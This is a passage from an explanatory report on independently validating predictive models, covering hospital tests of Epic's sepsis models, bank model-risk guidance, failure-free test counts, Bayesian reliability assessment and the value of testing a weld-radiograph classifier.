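These figures may be too favourable. About half of hospitals responded, and nobody audited their answers. A hospital could also count a quick look at a few dozen cases as an evaluation. According to Healthcare Dive, an earlier study in *Health Affairs* found that 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, which is close to the 2023 figure for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models.

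Hospitals were less likely to report local evaluation if they were small, rural, independent, government-owned or critical access (remote, with fewer than 25 beds), or if they did not use the leading supplier of electronic records. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins tested more often, which suggests that money and staff partly explain the difference. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test models that predict inpatients' risks than models that automate billing, a less risky use.

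When a hospital's staff evaluate a vendor's model, the test is both local and independent of the developer. But half of the hospitals with predictive AI used at least some models they had built themselves, and if the team that built a model also evaluates it, the test is local but not independent.

### Fresh data or a disinterested tester

When outsiders get a worse result than the developer, the model may be doing badly on unfamiliar patients, or the developer may have chosen a test that favoured the model. If unfamiliar patients explain the whole drop, the developer could run an honest test at a new hospital, and the buyer would not need an outsider.

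We have much better evidence about fresh data. In the review by Yu and colleagues, "external" refers to where the data came from, not who ran the test, so the drop they found mainly reflects new patients and equipment. The four-site test of Epic's newer model also suggests that results depend on where the data come from. The researchers used the same definition of sepsis and the same method at every site, but the AUC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Each site had retrained the model, though, so they were not testing identical copies.

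None of these studies isolated the effect of the tester's interests. That would require a developer and an outsider to test the same model on the same patients, with each free to choose a method. In the 2021 dispute, the developer and the outside testers used different patients and different definitions of sepsis.

A test in Massachusetts shows how much a tester's choices can affect the result. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's newer model during 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a blood test for lactate, which doctors use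 when they suspect sepsis.

An enthusiast could therefore accurately report 0.94 and a sceptic 0.75 for the same model at the same hospitals. That gap is almost as large as the one between Epic's best figure and Michigan's in 2021. It doesn't show how often developers exploit their freedom to choose how a model is tested, and at two of the four sites Epic's figures for the newer model were lower than those outsiders found. But a buyer can remove much of that freedom, and make a developer's own test considerably more trustworthy, by fixing the definition, the cut-off time and the alert threshold before anyone runs the test.

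### Independent validation in banks

Banks have long had detailed guidance on who should check a model, although errors in their models usually cause financial losses rather than deaths. US guidance from 2011 covered separate reporting lines for developers and validators, how banks paid them, and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers. It was meant to give validators what IEEE calls managerial independence, and some financial independence, but they could still work for the same bank as the developers.

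On 17 April 2026 three US regulators replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text still calls for "effective challenge" by people with the right expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. But it says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, calls this a notable shift away from independence.

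There is a reasonable case for the change. A knowledgeable colleague may find more errors than an outsider who doesn't understand the model, and industry feedback suggested that examiners and banks had applied the old guidance more rigidly than regulators intended. However, a regulator can check who a reviewer reports to much more easily than how rigorous the review is. A bank that wants a lenient review can now arrange one more easily, especially as the guidance says that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it.

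According to the Federal Reserve, banks generally validate a model before they first use it, but an urgent business need may justify starting earlier. In that case, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and add controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Similarly, a hospital could let a new sepsis model add alerts while nurses continue all their usual checks.

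The guidance covers conventional machine learning but leaves out generative AI and AI agents, the models that banks understand least, because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them.

### Objections to outside testing

Developers often keep their code and training data secret, so outsiders may lack the access to test a model thoroughly. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold such material from banks, but says the principles of model risk management still apply. The Michigan researchers measured the errors of Epic's proprietary model by comparing its scores with patients' records. Without the code, testers may struggle to explain why a model fails, but a buyer mostly needs to know how often it fails. Testers have more trouble getting both the running model and suitable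 cases to test it on, so usually only customers can test it. Before signing the contract, a buyer can ask for the right to test the model and publish the results.

Outsiders may also test on unrepresentative cases. This objection partly applies to the 2021 Michigan study, which came from one academic centre with unusually complicated patients. In the 2026 study, Epic's original model had an AUC of 0.65 at its worst site and 0.84 at its best. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in earlier outside tests varied more widely, from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital that read only the Michigan study might have rejected a model that would have worked fairly well on its own patients. But the developer's test sites can be just as unrepresentative, so the objection is a reason to test at several sites.

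Updates are a harder problem, because independent results can arrive years after a new version is released. Epic released its newer model in 2022, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time the four-site test appeared in February 2026. Testers can shorten the delay by running a new version silently alongside the old one, and regulators can approve some kinds of update in advance. An old test can also remain relevant after an update. Many hospitals never installed Epic's newer model, so the 2021 results still described the one they were using.

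### When another organisation's test is enough

A small hospital may have too few cases to test a model well on its own. The two critical access hospitals in the Massachusetts study had only 102 cases of sepsis between them in more than five months. Such a hospital has to rely largely on tests from elsewhere, which are more trustworthy if the tester had no stake in the result and more relevant if they examined the same version of the model. But all four sites in the 2026 study had retrained Epic's model, so their results don't show how well it works as delivered.

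The tester's patients should also resemble the hospital's own. Epic's newer model did better at the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two tertiary centres, which treat the most complicated cases. A community hospital could therefore expect a result closer to Emory's 0.90 than to Michigan's 0.82. A hospital that can't tell which site it resembles can check whether the worst result at any site would be good enough for its intended use.

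The newer model ranked patients better than the original did at all four sites, and another hospital can reasonably rely on that finding. It can't rely on another site's alert threshold, because the score that caught 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital has to test the model on its own patients to learn how many cases a given threshold will miss.

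## How many tests would show that a model is safe enough?

A hospital or factory that tests a model on its own cases has to decide how many to use. The number depends on how rare the dangerous errors have to be, so three hundred cases may be plenty for one purpose and almost useless for another.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong output with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p. If the uses are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance that n uses in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ.

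A tester who sees only successes wants to rule out high failure rates. A model that fails once in 100 uses would pass 10 tests in a row about 90 percent of the time, so 10 passes are weak evidence of a lower failure rate. The same model would pass 100 tests 37 percent of the time, and 299 tests just under 5 percent of the time. After 299 passes, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

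To find the number of tests for any other failure rate p, we set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so the tester needs about 3/p tests without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at 1,000 tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Under a day |
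| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 82 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 820 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

Ninety-five percent confidence means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the model is safe. If the model fails once during the test, a tester needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

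A thousand tests a day is optimistic for many models. A computer can label a weld image in a fraction of a second, but the tester also has to know the right answer, which may mean cutting the weld open. Tests for false clearances also need cracked welds. If 3 percent of welds have cracks, a tester who picks welds at random has to examine about 10,000 to find 300 cracked ones.

### The limits of testing for ultra-high reliability

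Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone cannot demonstrate the rates at the bottom of the table. Both concern conventional software, but the same arithmetic applies to a learned model.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

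The two NASA researchers also examine two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, successive fixes cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. But the common faults tend to appear first, so each new fault takes longer to find. If the fitted trend continued, the last fault testers would have to remove to reach the target would take about 340,000 years to appear.

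The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But testers can't confirm independence at that level without the same impossible amount of testing. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two learned models that check each other's outputs may also fail together, particularly if they were trained on the same data.

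Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can be run quickly in testing. Many models that make recommendations fit this description. With one input a day in service and ten a second in testing, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. But the test would use more than 400 million cases, each with a known answer, and few organisations could collect that many.

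*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if we start with no opinion about a system's failure rate and it runs for some number of hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for as many hours again without failing. We would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free testing to give a system even odds of surviving another billion. A tester who has only 1,000 hours, and wants even odds of the system surviving a million, must already believe in those odds almost fully before the test begins.

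The targets are strict but reasonable. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

### The miles needed for automated cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure bound to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. They calculated how far the cars would have to drive without a death, injury or crash to show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse than human drivers. They also calculated how long this would take 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

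| Human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 1 month |

These are minimum distances, because real cars crash. If automated cars had a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require 11 billion miles of driving, which would take about 500 years.

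The figures for injuries and crashes are much more encouraging than the figure for deaths. A developer could test for frequent harms before release, but a low crash rate wouldn't prove a low death rate, because a car that seldom crashes might do so at high speed.

Derek Jones, a software engineer, objected on a system-safety mailing list that 100 cars is an arbitrary number. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would take 14 years to cover 8.8 billion miles, enough to estimate the death rate to within 20 percent. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a developer could show before mass use, whereas Jones's fleet would already be in mass use. This answers the objection, because the public would bear the risk while the 100,000 cars were gathering the evidence.

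### Other grounds for a safety claim

An organisation can avoid having to show extreme reliability by adding separate safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear industry guidelines that forbid anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety has to come from other equipment. In principle, a second safeguard that fails once in 1,000 demands would bring the combined rate to one in 10 million, but only if the two fail independently.

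For a learned model, the second safeguard can be a monitor that overrides any output outside a safe range. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by a group that included Airbus, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, concluded that such monitors could keep aircraft adequately safe if they detect and intercept bad behaviour quickly enough. The monitor can be simple conventional software, which engineers know how to verify. It helps less where no simple rule separates good outputs from bad ones. A program can easily reject a command to bank an aircraft too steeply, but to catch a defective weld labelled "sound", it would have to be a good weld classifier itself.

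Mathematical proof is still a weak option for large neural networks. According to the National Academies, verification tools are orders of magnitude behind the vision models now in use.

A developer's past success is another possible ground for confidence in a model. Littlewood and Strigini show that if we start with no opinion about a development method, and all n of its past products met their reliability target, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90 percent. This is useful evidence but far short of near-certainty, and the formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

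Finally, an organisation can claim safety only for limited use over a short period. An airliner may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). That is too few to predict safe operation over the aircraft type's whole service life, but regulators initially need confidence only in a small fleet for perhaps six months. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports a claim about the next six.

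### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to combine grounds like these with test results. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test, and updates it on the results. But few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and when a test produces no failures, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the prior.

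In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to make only a limited statement, such as "we are 90 percent confident that the model meets its design goal". The assessor then uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

Suppose the developer of a weld classifier aimed for at most one dangerous error in 10,000 uses, and the buyer needs fewer than one in 1,000. Based on evidence from design and simulation, the buyer is 90 percent confident that the developer met its goal. Out of 100 classifiers with the same evidence, the buyer would therefore expect 90 to meet the goal and 10 to miss it.

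The worst assumption about the 90 good classifiers is that they only just meet the goal and fail once in 10,000 uses. For the other 10, the worst assumption is that they fail just over once in 1,000 uses, because classifiers that barely miss the limit are the hardest to tell from good ones. A much worse classifier would probably fail during the test, and the testers would catch it.

Now the testers run each classifier on 830 cases. About 83 of the 90 good ones pass every test, and so do about 4 of the 10 bad ones. This means 95 percent of the classifiers that pass are good. The buyer therefore reaches 95 percent confidence with 830 tests, compared with about 3,000 under the zero-failure bound.

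In general, if θ is the prior confidence, ε the design goal and p the limit the buyer needs, the confidence after n passes is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The number of tests depends strongly on θ.

| Prior confidence that the classifier meets its goal | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,700 |
| 50% | 3,300 |
| 80% | 1,700 |
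| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

With enough prior confidence, the formula requires no testing, as the last row shows. A buyer who skips the test on this basis needs evidence for that confidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a development method would need to have produced 18 products without a failure to justify 95 percent confidence, and someone would have had to establish that each product met its target. If the 90 percent in the worked example is only the developer's opinion, the buyer has skipped more than 2,000 tests because of that opinion.

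Initial confidence has as large an effect on the testing needed for cars. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles automated cars must drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they have no more fatal accidents than human drivers. The figure is 69 million miles if assessors start 90 percent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than humans. If they start only 10 percent confident, it is 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million.

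No amount of testing lets the method support a claim stricter than the design goal, because its prior allows for every good model failing exactly as often as the goal permits. If a failure occurs, the method can also require more testing than an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start. In one example with a single death, Zhao and colleagues need 3.9 billion miles even with 90 percent prior confidence, compared with about 1.2 billion for the ordinary calculation.

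### Test cases that differ from future cases

All these calculations assume that the test cases are representative of future cases, which is often untrue. A vendor's archive may contain only clear images, or a hospital may start treating a different group of patients. Such a change in patients can both make the model less accurate and make its test results less relevant.

A small untested share of cases can account for most of the danger. Suppose that 99 percent of a contractor's welds are thin carbon steel, and that testers have carefully measured the classifier's rate of dangerous errors on them as 1 in 10,000. The other 1 percent are thick stainless steel, which they did not test, and the classifier makes a dangerous error on 1 in 10 of these.

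| | Welds | Error rate | Dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin carbon steel (tested) | 99,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 10 |
| Thick stainless steel (untested) | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| All welds | 100,000 | About 1 in 900 | About 110 |

Stainless welds, the untested 1 percent, cause about 90 percent of the dangerous errors and make the overall rate of such errors 11 times the tested one. More carbon-steel tests would not reveal the problem. A random sample of 3,000 of the contractor's own welds probably would, because it would include about 30 stainless ones, and the classifier would get three of those wrong on average. If the contractor can reliably recognise stainless welds, it could also keep them away from the classifier.

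Three thousand images of the same 30 welds are not 3,000 independent tests, because a classifier that misses a crack in one image is likely to miss it in the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs that count a classifier's failures without separating false alarms from missed hazards, even when trying to use them cautiously. It also describes a problem with systems that act on their own warnings. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have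 happened if it hadn't braked. An organisation that hopes to rely on a vendor's operating record should therefore check that the record separates the types of error and explains how the vendor decided which outputs were wrong.

### Models that change after the test

A test result describes the version tested. Retraining a model may change any of its outputs, including those that were right before. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, so even a small correction to safety-critical software needs a long period without failures before anyone can trust it.

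Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old version's record still counts after an update. In their example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to show with 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident of this, it needs about 19 million more. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million more, which exceeds what the old version needed. The new version can need more miles because the assessor started with 90 percent confidence that the old version met a strict design goal, but has only a weaker belief about how the new version compares with the old one.

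Moving an unchanged model to a new setting has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an automated vehicle has passed 200 scenarios in its new setting. Adding up to 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised confidence from 84 percent to about 90 percent, where it levelled off.

The simplest protection is to stop the model from changing. AVSI expected the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation to be limited to models that don't learn in service. A buyer can ask for a contract that bars learning in service and requires a new test before each update. But a frozen model keeps its known faults until the next version passes its test.

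### What an independent test can settle

A few thousand test cases can be enough to estimate a moderate failure rate. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses the example of a model that detected 2,334 of 2,440 cones and missed 106, or 4.3 percent. The true miss rate on similar images is probably between 3.5 and 5.2 percent. The method then adds uncertainty to account for doubts about the quality of the test data, which are the main source of the remaining uncertainty.

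An independent test can show whether a fixed model meets a target failure rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, if the test cases represent its future use. It can sometimes do so for 1 in 10,000, if labelled cases are plentiful. At 1 in a million, testing before use is rarely enough, and at 1 in a billion every approval rests partly on other grounds, such as separate safeguards or experience with similar systems.

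Those who would skip the test are right that no test can prove the most extreme safety claims, but conventional software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini quote civil aviation guidance that set no numerical limit on software errors because the available methods could not provide enough confidence. An organisation that insisted on such proof only for machine learning would hold it to a stricter standard than aviation applied to its own software.

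A test that is too small to prove a model safe can still show that it is dangerous. If a model fails on average once in 100 uses, a test of 300 cases has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure. The original Epic sepsis model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis at Michigan's alert threshold, so a test on 10 patients with sepsis would probably have revealed about six or seven misses.

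Organisations should still measure ordinary failure rates, even though extreme ones are hard to measure. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability measurements matter for showing that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the UK principle that an organisation must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. He warns that an organisation that could measure reliability but merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

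Outsiders can often test the other grounds too. If an approval depends on a monitor catching 99 percent of a model's dangerous errors, testers can give the monitor about 300 representative errors and see whether it misses any.

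## When is a further test worth its cost?

Whether a contractor should pay to test a weld classifier on thousands of images depends on how much harm a missed defect would do and whether the test result could change the contractor's plans. Deciding whether to check the classifier's output on a single weld is a simpler version of the same question.

### The rule for a single output

Suppose a check costs c, an undetected error costs L, and the output is wrong with probability p. Acting on the output unchecked has an expected cost of p × L, so it is cheaper than checking when p is below c/L, assuming the check would catch any error. If an inspector charges £350 to examine a weld and a missed defect would cost £35,000, c/L is 1 in 100. The contractor saves money on average by skipping the inspection only if the chance of a defect is below 1 percent.

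Chow's reject rule is the classic form of this decision. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters, and weighed the cost of a wrong reading against the cost of a rejection, in which the machine does not name the character. If a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should name a character only when its reading is more than 80 percent likely to be correct. The rule doesn't require an exact probability. In the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), 88 percent and 96 percent lead to the same decision because both are above the threshold.

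Even a rough probability can be hard to get. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice, and that the costs of errors are usually unknown too. If the probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000).

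Some tools give no probability. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on document work from regulated finance and calculated how much of their output people would have to review to leave at most 1 percent of items wrong. When a tool stated no confidence, reviewers had to check everything because they had no basis for skipping any item. When a tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, they could skip about half, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. But when the tools summarised real company filings, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

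Trusting a model too much tends to do more harm than trusting it too little. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts for errors. Finding an error takes five minutes on average, and missing one causes ten hours of extra work. Checking is not worthwhile when fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. A worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it really does can lose 33.5 minutes per draft, compared with 7 minutes for one who thinks it makes ten times as many.

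To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.85 percent, the worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Those checks would themselves be a test of the model, and the effort they take would need its own justification.

### The value of testing a model

The value of information is the expected cost of deciding now minus the expected cost of deciding after the test. Suppose a factory can either use a weld classifier that costs almost nothing to run or pay £400,000 for inspectors, who miss nothing. The factory thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the classifier is good and will cause £10,000 of harm over the project, and a 10 percent chance that it is poor and will cause £1 million of harm.

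If the factory decides now, it will choose the classifier, at an expected cost of £109,000. If it first runs a test that always gives the right answer, it will use the classifier when it is good and the inspectors when it is poor. The expected cost is then 90 percent of £10,000 plus 10 percent of £400,000, or £49,000. The difference of £60,000 is the value of information, so the factory should buy the test if it costs less than that. A real test is worth less because it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

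Uncertainty about a model justifies a test only if some possible result would change the decision. If the inspectors cost £1.2 million, the factory would use even a poor classifier, so the test would be worth nothing.

*Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors would treat patients more aggressively if their predicted risk was at least 2 percent. In a sample of 500 patients, using the model did slightly better than giving everyone the more aggressive treatment.

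To test how reliable this result was, the researchers resampled the 500 patients 10,000 times. Treating everyone came out ahead in 24 percent of the resamples. They calculated the gain from switching to that strategy in those cases and averaged it over all 10,000 resamples. This average, the value of perfect information, was about one extra correctly treated patient per 2,000 decisions. That is very small for one hospital, but a national guideline would cover the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, so the gain would be about 400 patients annually.

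A follow-up paper, *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024), estimates the value of tests of different sizes. Testing the model on 1,000 more patients would capture about 80 percent of the value of perfect information, and testing it on more than 4,000 would add little. If doctors used a threshold of 5 or 10 percent instead of 2, even perfect information would be worth nothing, because using the model would so clearly be the best choice.

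### A classifier for weld radiographs

In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to a safety-critical decision. Some of them work at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The team trained a neural network to sort X-ray images of welds into four classes and tested it on 246 images. The test was not independent, because the team had built the classifier themselves.

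| True state of the weld | Labelled sound | Labelled cracked | Labelled porous | Labelled lack of penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 72 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Cracked | 2 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Porous (contains gas pockets) | 7 | 0 | 37 | 1 |
| Lack of penetration (weld metal missing from the joint) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The classifier labelled 94 percent of the images correctly. It wrongly cleared nine of the 169 defective welds, and none of those nine involved lack of penetration.

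The team then assigned a cost to each outcome. An inspector charges £350 per image. Three-quarters of failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost about £50,000 each. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost £240,000 on average. The mean cost of a failure is therefore £97,500, which the team applied in full to lack of penetration and in part to the other defects.

| Defect | Cost of repair | Mean cost of failure if nobody repairs it |
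|---|---|---|
| Cracking | £1,000 | £48,750 |
| Porosity | £500 | £9,750 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,000 | £97,500 |

The study compared three ways to inspect welds. In manual inspection, a person who is assumed to make no mistakes examines every image. In automated inspection, the contractor repairs whatever the classifier flags. In hybrid inspection, a person examines only the images that the classifier labels as cracked or lacking penetration.

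| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Manual inspection is cheapest for defective welds and hybrid inspection is cheapest for sound ones, but the contractor can't choose weld by weld because it doesn't know in advance which are defective. If the three defects are equally common, hybrid inspection is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5 percent of welds are sound.

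In a batch of 1,000 welds with 30 defects, hybrid inspection would cost about £148 per weld, compared with £395 for manual inspection. Under the hybrid method, nobody would inspect the welds labelled "sound", and the team estimates that about two of the 30 defective welds would go into service. Inspecting every weld labelled "sound" would catch those two, but about nine in ten welds carry that label, so most of the saving would disappear.

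Selective checks work better when they go to doubtful cases. In one calculation in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), AI scoring with selective human checks cost 35 percent less than human work alone when the permitted error rate was 5 percent, and 39 percent less when it was 0.01 percent.

### Why automation lost on a defect it never missed

The classifier labelled all 60 images of lack of penetration correctly, yet automated inspection came out £1,152 more expensive than manual inspection for that defect because of the prior the team chose. They treated every possible pattern of labels as equally likely before the test, which has the same effect as adding four imaginary images to the 60 real ones, one for each label the classifier could give.

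The classifier therefore has 61 correct labels out of 64, and one each of "sound", "cracked" and "porous". The "sound" label leads to a failure costing £97,500. A wrong defect label means paying for two repairs, which comes to £4,000 after "cracked" and £3,500 after "porous". Each correct label leads to a £3,000 repair. The average cost is

(97,500 + 4,000 + 3,500 + 61 × 3,000) / 64 = £4,500,

which matches the published £4,502 apart from simulation error. The imaginary miss alone adds about £1,520. Without the prior, automated inspection would cost £3,000 per weld and beat manual inspection by £350.

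More testing could also reverse the result. After n images with no mistakes, the average cost is (97,500 + 4,000 + 3,500 + 3,000(n + 1)) / (n + 4), which falls below £3,350 at 271 images, 211 more than the team had. The estimated chance of a miss is then 1 in 275, close to the c/L threshold of 350/97,500, or about 1 in 279. By the zero-failure bound, it would take more than 800 images to show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below that threshold. The expected-cost calculation needs fewer because it uses an average estimate of the miss rate instead of a cautious upper limit.

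For cracks and porosity, the classifier cost more than manual inspection mainly because of defects it actually missed. The published porosity figure of £2,424 doesn't follow from the published counts, which give about £2,150, but manual inspection is much cheaper using either figure.

### What further verification is worth

Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that, for 100 radiographs of welds that lack penetration, further verification would be worth at most £5,107. They conclude that a contractor should decline any test that costs more. The figure is an upper bound because it assumes the test removes all uncertainty. It also appears to include the benefit of learning exactly what a failure would cost, which no test of a classifier could reveal. With the failure cost fixed at its mean, the value falls to about £3,300.

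All of this value comes from saving inspectors' fees. Without further testing, the contractor would use the perfect inspector for these welds, so the test could change that choice only by showing that the classifier is good enough to replace the inspector. Skipping the test would increase the contractor's spending on inspection but would not put anyone in greater danger.

The result also changes when the contractor has to choose one method for a whole batch. In the batch with 97 percent sound welds, hybrid inspection is so much cheaper that manual inspection would be the better choice only if the classifier missed more than about 28 percent of welds lacking penetration. A classifier that bad would almost never get 60 out of 60 right. By this calculation, a further test for that defect is worth almost nothing, even though the hybrid method would let about two defective welds into service.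 Whether the contractor can accept that depends heavily on the cost assumptions.

### How the result depends on the assumptions

Di Francesco and colleagues assume that the inspector never makes a mistake. They call this unrealistic, but chose it as the hardest standard for the classifier to meet. If the inspector missed more than about 1.2 percent of welds lacking penetration, or 3.8 percent of cracked ones, automated inspection would be cheaper for that defect. They give no error rates for real inspectors, so their results don't establish that manual inspection is better in practice.

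The calculation assumes that every missed defect causes a failure. This is cautious, because a small pore may never do any harm. On the published counts, automated inspection would be cheaper for all three defects if fewer than about 16 percent of missed defects led to failure. A contractor with good records of old defects could replace the assumption with a measured rate.

The prior carries the same weight as one image per label. Before the test, it implies a 25 percent chance that the classifier will miss a given defect, which is harsh for a type of model that earlier research had already shown could do the job. If the prior had a fifth of this weight, it would no longer tip the result against automation for lack-of-penetration defects. But dropping it altogether would mean concluding from 60 successes that the classifier can never miss. Sadatsafavi and colleagues (2024) suggest a similar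 flat prior for samples that contain no errors. When 60 images leave the result this dependent on the prior, the contractor should calculate it under several priors and be suspicious if only the most optimistic one favours skipping the test.

The calculation assumes that money captures all the harm. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values preventing one death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, more than five times the £240,000 assigned to a major failure. If each major failure also killed one person, the mean failure cost would rise from £97,500 to about £432,000. Automated inspection would then need 1,226 faultless images instead of 271 to be the cheapest option for lack-of-penetration defects. Hybrid inspection would be cheapest overall only if about 96 percent of welds were sound.

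The price assigned to a death therefore matters more here than any refinement of the statistics. An organisation that can't agree on a price can still calculate the price at which its decision would change. Lijo gives the example of an AI tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. The tool is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. People who disagree about exactly how long an error takes to fix may still agree on whether it takes more or less than 600 minutes.

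### Gross disproportion

Under the ALARP principle in UK safety law, whoever has the legal duty to control a risk must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that a measure can be required even if it costs more than its benefit is worth in money.

The legal test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. The case's authority is open to dispute. SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a British safety magazine, notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal case,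 and that it predates the 1974 Act on which modern enforcement is based.

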